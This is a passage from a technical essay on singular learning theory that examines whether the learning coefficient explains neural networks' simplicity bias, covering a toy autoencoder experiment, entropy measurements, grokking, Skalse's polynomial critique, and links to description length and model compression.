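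Skalse is right that the limit can be far off. Even for the analytic loss a²b², about 10³⁹ samples would be needed before the central box held 90% of the settings with loss below 1/n. The concentration is so slow because the crossing and the arms of a²b² have the same λ and differ only in multiplicity. A difference in λ between two phases changes their odds by a power of n, so this example doesn't undermine the trade-off itself.

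### A test on a toy autoencoder

Chen and colleagues looked for the trade in a network small enough to analyse exactly. It is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a bottleneck. The input is a list of six numbers, all zero except one, which is a random number between 0 and 1 in a random position. The network compresses the list to two numbers and reconstructs it as

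ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. It has 18 parameters.

The columns of W are six arrows in a plane, one for each input position. If two arrows are less than 90° apart, activating one input also raises the output for the other. Only four arrows fit in the plane without this interference. With more than four, negative biases can suppress the interference, and longer arrows partly compensate for the signal the biases remove. Chen and colleagues proved that several such arrangements in which the arrows form a regular polygon are critical points of the population loss, where its slope is zero.

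The 6-gon represents all six inputs. The 5-gon represents five and always outputs zero for the sixth, which accounts for about four fifths of its loss.

| Solution | λ | Loss | Half the squared distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5-gon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

Near the 5-gon and the 6-gon, the loss is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates, so λ is half the number of directions in which the loss changes. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the 6-gon and gives λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 7. A positive sixth bias makes the network output the sixth input's average value, 1/12, instead of zero. This lowers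 the loss slightly, but the loss then depends on those three parameters again.

The 5-gon fits worse than the 6-gon but is more degenerate, so the posterior should switch to the 6-gon as the sample size n grows. Chen and colleagues' version of the free energy formula predicts the switch at n = 601.

To check this, they sampled the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to visit each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. They gave every parameter a standard normal prior. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points, keeping 3,000 settings in all. They then classified each setting by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases. They also projected the sampled settings onto a plane and examined examples from each cluster to check that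 settings with the right number of corners were close to the known polygons.

The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 samples. The classification became increasingly uncertain below about 400 samples, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into any agreement there. The results are therefore not a good test of the predicted switch from a square to the 5-gon at about 380 samples.

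The agreement on 600 is less impressive than it looks, because the formula's two leading terms predict a switch at about 445 (with Δλ = 1.5 and ΔL = 0.02055). Chen and colleagues get 601 by adding a constant for the prior. The 6-gon's longer arrows and larger biases put it farther from the origin than the 5-gon, which lowers its log prior density by 2.75 nats. At n = 601, the 5-gon's advantages of 9.6 nats from its lower λ and 2.75 nats from the prior balance its 12.35 nats of extra loss.

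Other constants are as large as the prior constant. Each direction that affects the loss contributes a Gaussian integral with a factor of √(2π), and the 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon. These factors favor the 6-gon by 2.76 nats, which almost exactly cancels the prior constant. The curvature of the loss and the amount of room the unused arrow has to move also contribute. Chen and colleagues leave out all of these terms because they assume the prior contributes most.

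They also scale the loss differently in the probability model and the table. The model is proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x, w)‖²), so the energy of each sample is half its squared error, but the table lists full squared errors. According to their description of the sampling, they used the model with the ½. If so, the loss gap is half as large, and their calculation should predict the switch at about 1,300 instead of 601. The omitted constants would then have to favour the 6-gon by about 6 nats to bring the predicted switch down to 650. If the code used the full squared error, the prediction of 601 needs no correction except for the omitted constants.

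A single switch also can't show whether the entropy advantage grows as λ log n or is constant, since either could balance the difference in loss at one value of n. Between 400 and 1,000 samples, the 5-gon's entropy advantage grows by 1.4 nats, while its energy disadvantage grows by 12.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a posterior can favor a worse-fitting, more degenerate solution and then shift away from it as data accumulate, but much weaker evidence that λ determines how strongly the posterior favors that solution.

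The sample size is modest, but the network is tiny. At the switch it has more than 30 samples per parameter, whereas the networks that made generalisation puzzling have fewer than one. (The same polygons also appear during training with SGD, which is a separate line of evidence.)

### Measuring volume directly

Physicists can measure entropy without using λ. They estimate the volume of weight space that has a given training loss and test accuracy, and take its logarithm. This volume includes everything that the free energy formula puts into constants, so the method doesn't depend on n being large.

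Direct sampling would almost never find a network that fits the data. The Wang–Landau algorithm instead uses a random walk that penalises combinations of training and test performance it has already visited. It keeps a running estimate g of the volume for each combination. At each step, it proposes a small change to the weights and accepts it with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the estimates for the current and proposed combinations. It then multiplies the estimate for the combination it ends up in by a factor greater than 1. Moves to common combinations soon become less likely to be accepted, so the walk reaches rare ones. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm shrinks the factor and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

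An early application, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), used a small network on points arranged in spirals and found that entropy helped generalisation. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to more tasks and larger networks. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance of the highest-entropy networks, which are the typical ones at that loss, with the average for networks trained by SGD.

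| Task | Parameters | Training examples | Typical networks compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying points on spirals | 116 in the smallest network | 40 | Better |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | Generally better |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 43,604 | 2,500 | Better |
| Electronic properties of polymers | 38,501 | About 450 | Slightly better or equal |
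| Regression on spirals, widest network | Over 1 million | 250 | About equal |

(In the last row the comparison is with Adam, a variant of SGD, because ordinary SGD did much worse.)

The typical classifier guessed at random when training loss was high and generalised well when it was low. Yang and colleagues conclude that solutions that generalise take up more of weight space than solutions that fit the training data equally well but don't generalise.

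The advantage of typical networks over trained ones shrank as the networks became wider. This doesn't necessarily count against the explanation, which is meant to cover large networks. The explanation needs trained networks to do about as well as typical ones, and the widest network came closest to that. In the narrow networks, SGD reached solutions that generalised worse than volume alone would predict.

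Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found the opposite in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They wanted to reconcile Yang and colleagues' results with a 2024 experiment by Peleg and Hein, who drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training samples and found that these networks generalised worse than ones trained by SGD. Pakman and colleagues measured volumes in networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, and trained the same networks by gradient methods for comparison.

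In the basic design, the typical network that correctly classified all 30 training images of handwritten digits scored 28.5% on new images. Networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, scored 58.7%. With 300 training images, the scores were 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 they were 75.0% and 88.5%. Typical networks did better than the 10% expected from guessing, even with very few images, but much worse than trained ones.

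Pakman and colleagues attribute the earlier disagreement to the amount of data. They argue that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that volume becomes the main factor as data accumulate. The gap between typical networks and those trained by SGD did narrow as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, for every combination of network and dataset they tried. But from 300 to 600 images, it widened slightly in three of the six.

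Sample size alone can't explain the difference in results either. Yang and colleagues used only 250 handwritten digits, which is within the range that Pakman and colleagues studied, and still found that typical networks generally did better than trained ones. Their network for that task had only 362 parameters, so it had far more data per parameter than Pakman and colleagues' networks. But data per parameter doesn't fully explain the difference, because typical solutions did as well as trained ones even in Yang and colleagues' widest network, which had over a million parameters and 250 examples. The two groups also used different criteria to select networks. Yang and colleagues used training loss, which is lower when correct answers are more confident, while Pakman and colleagues required only that every training answer be correct.

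Neither experiment tests the role of λ. The weights can only be +1 or −1, so they cannot change continuously, and the volume law that defines λ does not apply. The scarce-data result is still important because simplicity bias is supposed to matter most when data is scarce, yet volume explains only part of the bias in these networks under that condition. Extending the measurements to much larger networks would take a lot of computing time, since the slowest run with 600 images took 645 hours.

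### Grokking

Researchers have also looked for competing phases in *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise. A common example task is addition modulo a prime. The network seems to memorise the training sums first and learn the rule later, so the task appears to have two kinds of solution with very different amounts of structure.

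Some researchers describe grokking as a first-order phase transition, a jump between two distinct states like the freezing of water. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises one such model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which memorisation and generalisation are competing minima, and which one is more stable changes with the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or the training time. Simulations showed hysteresis, meaning the system stayed in its old state after the other had become more stable.

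Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, tested this explanation by measuring entropy in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on arithmetic tasks. They found no entropy barrier between memorising and generalising, meaning no range of intermediate test accuracies with much less volume than either end. They compare memorisation to a liquid cooling so fast that it becomes a glass, and later generalisation to the glass slowly relaxing towards a more stable arrangement. High-entropy networks also generalised better, by a wider margin than in Yang and colleagues' earlier experiments.

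A barrier in the loss could also trap a network. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that networks stay in a low-accuracy phase until the noise in SGD pushes them over such a barrier. In its experiments on purely linear networks, escape times followed the Arrhenius law, which describes how long a physical system takes to cross an energy barrier. The experimenters deliberately created the trap by changing the regularisation, and the networks learned after a delay without memorising anything first. A delay followed by a jump is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) makes the same point about the wider literature, where researchers have inferred different kinds of transition from similar learning curves.

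Grokking also differs from the Bayesian switch in the toy autoencoder because its training set stays fixed. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate the question of which solution the posterior prefers from that of when SGD moves between solutions. To address the first question, they derive λ for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo 67, each hidden unit has 201 weights and, in a generic solution to the task, adds 100 to λ. In a regular model it would add 100.5, so generic solutions are hardly degenerate. If several units duplicate one another, only the distinct ones count, and λ can be much lower.

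In their account, the generalising and memorising solutions both have almost zero training loss, but the generalising one has a lower λ. If that is right, grokking involves no sacrifice of fit for degeneracy on the training data, and the posterior would favour the generalising solution because of entropy alone. λ would also *fall* when the network starts to generalise, whereas in the autoencoder it rises when the posterior switches to the 6-gon. The data for such a task is also limited, since addition modulo 67 has only 4,489 possible sums and a network trained on all of them has no unseen sums to generalise to.

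*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested, in modular addition and the toy autoencoder, whether the difference in free energy between two phases predicts how long a network takes to move from one to the other. It found mixed evidence. The height of any barrier between the phases should also affect this time, but estimating that height remains an open problem.

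High entropy may still distinguish solutions that look identical on ordinary tests. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) concludes that high entropy reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it trains on something new. The experiment compared high-entropy networks for addition modulo 67 with other networks that had the same constraint on the size of their weights. Both groups had perfect test accuracy, so a difference in robustness would point to entropy.

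## Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

The free energy formula contains a loss and a learning coefficient λ, and both come from the excess loss K(w). Neither depends on the description length of the network's function, or on what the network does with inputs that the data source never produces. Preferring low λ therefore means preferring simple functions only if functions with low λ tend to be simple. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that nothing in the theory ensures this.

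Skalse was objecting in part to an introductory post by Jesse Hoogland, a researcher who works on the theory. The post equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. Skalse rejects the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. λ depends on how a machine's weights encode its functions, so the same function can have a low λ in one machine and a high λ in another.

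### Skalse's polynomial machine

His example is a Bayesian learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

(Skalse first published the terms in the opposite order, with θ₁ as the constant term. He reversed them after a commenter pointed out that the original order favoured the constant function.)

The learner sees one data point, the output 1 at the input 1. The constant 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant the most sensible guess, but says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in weight space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around the constant. The learner would then favour the most complicated of the five.

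His count of directions is right at the most degenerate settings. If θ₁ is 1 and the other 14 weights are zero, the machine computes x⁴, and changing any one of those 14 weights has no effect. If θ₁₁ to θ₁₅ are all 1 and the rest are zero, it computes the constant 1, and only 13 independent directions leave the function unchanged to first order. But λ measures volume, which also depends on what happens when several weights change together.

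Nobody in the thread calculated λ for this machine, but it takes only a few steps. Suppose first that the data include at least five distinct inputs, which is enough to determine a polynomial of degree four. K then lies between two fixed multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Constant factors do not affect λ, so the sum can stand in for K. Each coefficient has its own weights, so the five terms can be treated separately:

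- If the target value of a coefficient is not zero, the error varies in one ordinary direction. This gives λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 1.
- If the target value is zero and the coefficient is a product of k weights, the squared error is the square of that product. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = k, as in the earlier example a²b², where k was 2.

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) state in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that combining terms with separate weights adds their λs and also adds the amounts by which each m exceeds 1.

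| Coefficient | Weights multiplied | m if the target is x⁴ | m if the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x² | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| constant | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Whole machine** | 15 | **11** | **7** |

Every coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whatever its target, so both functions have λ = 5/2. They differ only in multiplicity.

With Skalse's single data point, even that difference disappears, and all five functions have λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The only requirement is that the five terms add up to 1 at x = 1. Since θ₁ appears on its own in that sum, changing it always changes the sum at the same rate. The exact solutions therefore form a smooth 14-dimensional surface, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it.

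Skalse says the example extends easily to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. If the pattern of products stays the same, 500,000 weights give only about 1,000 coefficients, so 50,000 distinct inputs would determine the polynomial, and λ would be about 500 for every target.

He is still right that the machine is biased towards x⁴. Suppose each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, and compare the targets ½x⁴ and ½, which lie well inside the machine's range. For n = 50,000, the prior probability that all five coefficients fall within 1/√n of their target values is about 8,600 times greater for ½x⁴, because a product of five such weights is often close to zero and seldom close to ½. But this bias comes from the multiplicity and the constant terms of the free energy, so the example does not show that a complicated function can have a lower λ.

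### A machine that does favour the complicated function

A different machine, which is not from the thread, repairs the argument. It has a single weight w and computes

f_w(x) = 1 + w³(1 − w) + (1 − w)(x⁴ − 1).

All the training inputs are 1 or −1, and the target output is always 1, with some random noise. At both inputs x⁴ − 1 is zero, so the last term vanishes and the machine's error is w³(1 − w). It is zero at two settings:

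- At w = 1 the machine computes the constant 1. The error is proportional to 1 − w nearby, so the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2.
- At w = 0 the machine computes x⁴. The error is close to w³ nearby, so the loss grows like w⁶ and λ = 1/6.

Both functions fit perfectly, and the posterior odds in favour of x⁴ grow as n^(1/2 − 1/6) = n^(1/3), so more data of the same kind make the learner more confident in the complicated function. With a flat prior and unit-variance noise, and ignoring the effect of the noise on the fit, x⁴ is about 8 times as probable as the constant at n = 1,000 and about 31 times at n = 50,000.

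Now replace the last (1 − w) by w:

f_w(x) = 1 + w³(1 − w) + w(x⁴ − 1).

This machine computes the constant 1 at w = 0 and x⁴ at w = 1, so the constant now has the lower λ and the posterior favours it by the same factor. Because the change has no effect at the training inputs, the two machines have the same loss at every w, the same λs and the same posterior over w. But the posterior favours the simple function in one machine and the complicated function in the other.

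The reversal is possible because the data come from only two inputs, and the two functions agree there. But λ can favour a complicated function even when the inputs cover a whole interval. Take

f_w(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴).

If the true function is x⁴, the error near w = 0 is proportional to w³ and λ = 1/6. If the true function is the constant 1, the error near w = 1 is proportional to w − 1 and λ = 1/2. The expected error of a Bayesian learner is about λ/n, so a learner using this model needs three times as many samples to learn the constant as to learn x⁴ equally well. Exchanging 1 and x⁴ in the formula also reverses this comparison.

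Skalse's general claim therefore holds even though his example fails. The assumptions of singular learning theory are true of machines biased toward simple functions and of machines biased toward complicated ones, so they alone can't explain the simplicity bias of neural networks.

### What the defenders replied

Murfet accepted that such machines could exist. In his view, λ was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic complexity. In a given model, refining a nearly correct setting can take little extra information near x² and a great deal near the zero function. He thought Kolmogorov complexity and λ were related but different.

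He also agreed that expository writing about the theory had misled people. At a meeting in Berkeley and elsewhere, he had met people who believed the theory had already explained why neural networks in particular generalise. He could list only a few results specific to neural networks: values of λ for networks of tanh units, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work on deep linear networks. At that point, he valued the theory as a way to understand phase transitions and emergent structure, which he thought might eventually lead back to generalisation.

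Another commenter argued that Skalse was asking for the wrong kind of simplicity. The prediction that light takes a locally fastest route through a medium is informative, even though that route need not be the simplest. Similarly, a theory based on the loss landscape can make non-trivial predictions without involving program length. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of learning, but it doesn't help explain simplicity bias, which is a preference for functions that are simple by some standard other than λ.

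Hoogland suspected that the polynomial machine was a special case because its symmetries are *global*. For example, multiplying θ₂ by a number and dividing θ₃ by the same number leaves the function unchanged everywhere in weight space. Neural networks also have *local* symmetries, which exist only at some settings of the weights. His example was a ReLU network with one input, whose graph consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them disappears from the graph, and moving this hidden kink along the straight stretch doesn't change the network's output. A function with fewer visible kinks leaves more hidden ones to move, so simpler functions should have more local degeneracy. On this view, we should compare how far λ at each solution lies below the highest λ in the model.

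His description of the polynomial machine isn't quite right, because the machine does have extra degeneracy at some functions. The settings with θ₂θ₃ = c form a smooth hyperbola when c is not zero, but two crossing lines when c = 0. These crossings raise m but don't change λ, so they don't make Skalse's example work either. The distinction is still useful, because a symmetry shared by every function can't make a learner prefer one function to another.

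Skalse replied that Hoogland was probably right about neural networks, but that the connection depends entirely on how the weights encode functions. Hoogland agreed, but hoped for something like universality in physics, where systems with the same symmetries behave alike near a critical point even if their details differ. If the same were true of networks, most details of the encoding would not matter. Skalse doubted this, since fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways, as do LSTMs and transformers.

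Hoogland also raised the ambitious possibility that the loss landscape contains all the information relevant to generalisation. The two machines with the interchanged factor are a counterexample when the data come only from 1 and −1. Their loss landscapes are identical, so no one could tell from the landscapes which minimum computes the constant.

### Narrow targets in linear networks

The most specific argument for a link in neural networks came from a commenter who imagined a network with four hidden units learning from data generated by a network with three. The extra unit can have the same input weights as another unit, with the output weight divided between the two in any proportion, or it can be idle, which gives the freedom described earlier. A target that needed all four units would leave no such freedom, so the best settings for the three-unit target should be more degenerate.

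Linear networks allow an exact test. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a 4 × 4 matrix A and then by a 4 × 4 matrix B. It has 32 weights and computes the matrix BA. The rank of the true matrix is the number of hidden units that the target needs. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe worked out λ for such networks in 2005. In the form that Ferry and colleagues give, with h hidden units and a true matrix of rank ρ, four inputs and four outputs give

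λ = ½ min over s of [8ρ − ρ² + s(4 − ρ) + (4 − ρ − s)(h − ρ − s)],

where s runs over the whole numbers from 0 up to the smaller of 4 and h, minus ρ. For h = 4 and ρ = 0, the expression in brackets is 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16 as s goes from 0 to 4. The minimum is 12, so λ = 6.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula that also covers deeper linear networks. The last column of the table uses this formula for networks with at least four weight matrices, all 4 × 4, and no bias terms.

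| True rank | λ with 4 hidden units | m with 4 hidden units | λ with 8 hidden units | λ with four or more matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

With four hidden units, λ never falls as the rank rises, as the argument predicts, but the effect is modest. A regular model with 32 parameters would have λ = 16. Most of the reduction from 16 comes from a global symmetry that applies to every target. Multiplying A by any invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. This symmetry has 16 dimensions and lowers λ by 8. Local degeneracy lowers it by at most another 2.

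Even so, the difference can matter at ordinary sample sizes. At n = 50,000, a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by 10.8 nats. Suppose that the true matrix has one singular value of 1 and three of 0.001, and that the inputs and the noise have unit variance. Dropping the three small singular values worsens the fit by only 0.075 nats over the whole sample. The posterior therefore concentrates near rank-one matrices, which fit slightly worse but are more degenerate. Here the trade-off does favour the simpler function, in the sense of low rank.

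With eight hidden units, the formula gives λ = 8 for every rank, so the preference disappears from λ. Widening the hidden layer further doesn't change this. Each entry of BA is now a sum of many products, and these sums spread the prior over matrices smoothly enough that any differences in volume between matrices are constant factors rather than powers of n. Having spare hidden units is therefore not enough to give a narrow target a lower λ, although the commenter's argument might suggest that adding more would strengthen the effect.

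Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity. The identity matrix returns the input unchanged. In the network with four hidden units, it has λ = 8, the highest value in the column. A rank-one matrix built from eight arbitrary decimals has λ = 7, although it takes much longer to describe than the identity.

In a larger network, λ for the same matrix can also depend on the rest of the network and on the data. Ferry and colleagues study low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network by adding a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix. In their linear approximation, λ follows the formula above if every relevant change in BA changes the network's output on the data. If some changes don't affect that output, λ can be different, and the most degenerate solutions may have a different rank from the true one. The same problem arises in the one-weight machine trained at 1 and −1, where several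 functions agree on the data and λ determines which is favored.

### Narrow targets in networks of tanh units

Practical networks are not linear, and tanh networks fit the narrow-target argument much better. Take one input, one output and four hidden units, so that the network computes

f(x) = v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x) + v₃ tanh(u₃x) + v₄ tanh(u₄x).

If the target needs all four units, all eight weights matter and λ = 4. If it needs only three, the fourth unit can copy the third. The sum of the two units' output weights and the weighted average of their input weights must then both be right. These two combinations and the four weights of the first two units make six ordinary directions, which together contribute 3 to λ. How the output weight is divided between the copies makes no difference. If the two input weights move apart by δ while their weighted average stays fixed, the function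 changes by order δ² and the loss by order δ⁴, which contributes 1/4 and brings λ to 3.25.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives general upper bounds that separate the units the target needs from the redundant ones. Each needed unit adds half its number of weights to the bound. The redundant units add less because they share constraints. If their input weights are small, they affect the function mainly through the sum of the products vᵢuᵢ, then the sum of vᵢuᵢ³, and so on. Several units can jointly satisfy the constraints on the first few sums, and the later sums are automatically small.

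Kurumadani notes that, for tanh units with one input, the bounds agree with the exact values of λ that Aoyagi found in 2009. Substituting into these bounds gives the following.

| Hidden units the target needs | λ in a network of 4 units | λ in a network of 128 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.65 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 7.61 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 8.59 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 9.57 |
| 128 | – | 128 |

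λ now rises with every unit the target needs, and widening the network does not remove the effect. In the network of 128 units, each of the first few needed units adds about 1 to λ, while a target that needs them all has a λ more than 20 times that of the zero function. Curvature makes the difference. A linear network can pool any number of hidden units into a single matrix, but tanh units with different input weights compute different functions, so a target that needs many of them ties down many weights.

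These values hold in the limit of unlimited data, and a wide network may be far from that limit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* examines a tanh network with one input and 128 hidden units when the target is the zero function. The network's output contains increasingly complicated components whose typical size falls exponentially. Only the largest are detectable with n samples, so only a few combinations of weights matter at first, and more matter as n grows. In a sampling experiment, λ-hat rose roughly as the square of log n instead of staying constant.

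The post concludes that the limiting value would appear only with an astronomically large amount of data, but it takes that value to be 64. It gets this number by setting all 128 output weights to zero, which leaves the 128 input weights free. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, objected that λ has a much lower upper bound. The value in the table, 5.65, supports the objection. Crossings among the families of solutions lower λ far below 64, so the plateau should arrive with much less data than the post estimates. The mechanism remains plausible, and it implies that the zero function is even easier to learn at ordinary sample sizes than its limiting λ suggests. But the limiting values in the table may not give the right differences between targets at a given n.

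### The premise about architectures

To get from degeneracy to simplicity, the explanation must assume that when two of an architecture's solutions fit about equally well, the one that computes the simpler function has the lower λ. The difference in λ also has to appear at the resolution that n samples provide. The assumption about λ holds in the limit for one-input tanh networks if simplicity means needing few hidden units. For linear networks, if simplicity means low rank, it holds when the hidden layer is narrow but not when it is wide. For the one-weight machines, whether it holds depends on a single factor in the formula.

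Carroll, who wrote one of the expository posts that Skalse criticised, expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice. He pointed to a small network in which the posterior gave more weight to a solution that used one node than to one that used two. Skalse agreed, but still objected that the link has to be assumed, and that the assumptions needed would explain the bias without λ.

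That complaint is too strong for the tanh networks. The methods of singular learning theory can derive the premise from how tanh units combine, and λ also determines how fast the preference grows with n. But the derivation depends on the parameter–function map, as Skalse says it must. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested in the thread that studying this map could count as part of learning theory for singular models, and might yield bounds on λ. If so, the disagreement is partly about what to call that study.

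The narrow-target argument also depends on an assumption about the world. Skalse asked whether it assumed that networks have the right bias for real problems. The commenter answered that it assumed only that small networks are a better match for whatever generates real data. Skalse replied that the two assumptions are equivalent if networks favour functions that small networks can compute, which he thought was not too hard to justify. That last claim is the one that matters for simplicity bias, and the tanh values support it.

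A preference for functions that small networks can compute is still narrower than a preference for functions with short programs. Another commenter in the thread gave the example of a program with a loop. Such a program can be very short, but a feed-forward network has no loops and can't easily express the same function.

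## How is the learning coefficient related to description length and Kolmogorov complexity?

Carroll's hunch that λ and Kolmogorov complexity usually agree has some mathematical support. Under suitable assumptions, λ log n is the length of a message that describes a solution. But the sender and receiver already share the network's architecture, and the message describes the solution only as precisely as n samples justify, whereas C(f) measures an exact description that relies only on a general-purpose programming language.

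### Two measures of complexity

| | Kolmogorov complexity C(f) | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | A function | A setting of the weights, in a given model with a given data source |
| Stays the same under | A change of programming language, up to an added constant | Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the weights |
| Range | Whole numbers with no upper limit | Positive fractions up to d/2, where d is the number of weights |
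| Counts | Bits needed to specify the function exactly | Bits needed for each halving of a small remaining error |

One function can have several values of the learning coefficient λ, but it has only one Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the model f_w(x) = 1 + w³(1 − w) computes the constant function 1 both at w = 0, where λ = 1/6, and at w = 1, where λ = 1/2.

The learning coefficient λ also depends on the inputs. The first one-weight machine in the previous section computes x⁴ at w = 0, where λ is 1/6 if every input is 1 or −1. If the inputs instead cover an interval and x⁴ is the true function, λ at w = 0 is 1/2, because a small change in w then changes the output proportionally.

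The learning coefficient λ depends much more on the encoding than the Kolmogorov complexity C(f) does. Changing the programming language increases C(f) by at most the length of an interpreter for the old language, as the standard proof in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) shows. This increase hardly matters for functions whose shortest programs are very long. But changing how the weights encode functions can alter λ, which multiplies log n in the free energy, so the effect on the free energy grows with the amount of data n.

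The last row of the table uses the earlier reading of λ as a number of bits per halving. Murfet puts this as a formula in a reply to *Proof idea*, an online sketch of a proof linking the two theories. Reducing the excess loss from ε to η takes about

λ log₂(ε/η)

further bits. In the toy autoencoder, cutting the excess loss by a factor of about a thousand takes 85 bits near the 6-gon, which has λ = 8.5, and 70 bits near the 5-gon, which has λ = 7. The bits needed to reach the neighbourhood of either polygon are not part of the count.

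### A message of length λ log n

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to the *minimum description length* principle, which ranks models by the length of the message needed to transmit the data with them. In the paper's setup, the message has two parts. The first names a probability distribution from a finite list that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The second gives the n samples in a code suited to that distribution. If the sender and receiver both knew the true distribution, they would need only the second part. The *redundancy* is the number of extra bits compared with that ideal.

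Every distribution the network can express is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of one on the list. The length of a name in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of weight space that comes within ε of the named distribution. If that share is 1/1,024, the name is 10 bits long. For the two valleys on the interval from −1 to 1, at ε = 0.0001, K = w² has a share of 1% and a name of 6.6 bits, and K = w⁴ has a share of 10% and a name of 3.3 bits.

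A finer list allows a closer match to the data but needs longer names. The best compromise is to make ε proportional to 1/n. The best-fitting distribution typically differs from the truth by about 1/n anyway, so a finer list would lengthen the names without shortening the second part much. If ε were larger by a factor g that grows with n, the names would be shorter by only about λ log g, but the data could take about g more nats. Putting ε = a/n, for a constant a, into the volume law gives

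redundancy = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

These are the same terms as in the free energy formula, so the trade-off between energy and entropy is also a trade-off between the lengths of the two parts of a message. In the earlier example with Δλ = 3 and ΔL = 0.01, choosing the degenerate phase at n = 500 shortens the name by 27 bits and lengthens the encoded data by 7 bits. The better-fitting solution's longer name is sent only once, while the reduction in data length grows with the number of samples.

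The theorem is limited as an account of simplicity. It shows that a code of this length exists, but the code favours low λ because Urdshals and colleagues chose to give short names to distributions that fill a lot of weight space. They describe those distributions as simple according to the model's own implicit bias. Balasubramanian's rule of equal weight for distinguishable distributions would instead give every name roughly the same length. The message also leaves out the architecture, however complicated.

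The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution and that the samples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language. They partly avoid this problem by treating each block of training text as one sample, but this doesn't cover later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Compressing language models

Engineers shrink networks by *quantisation*, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument that the number of values needed depends on λ. If the spacing is h, each cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d, and this should be no larger than the volume of settings whose excess loss is below the tolerance ε. Solving for h gives roughly

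(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight, or λ log₂(1/ε) bits for the whole network.

They compared compressibility with λ in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and copies of each saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each copy, they rounded the parameters to a grid and found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. They chose the range of the grid to minimise the loss after rounding.

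One way to estimate λ is to let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a force pulling them back, and measure the average rise in loss. Multiplying that rise by nβ, where β is the inverse temperature, gives the estimate λ-hat. This works because λ is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature.

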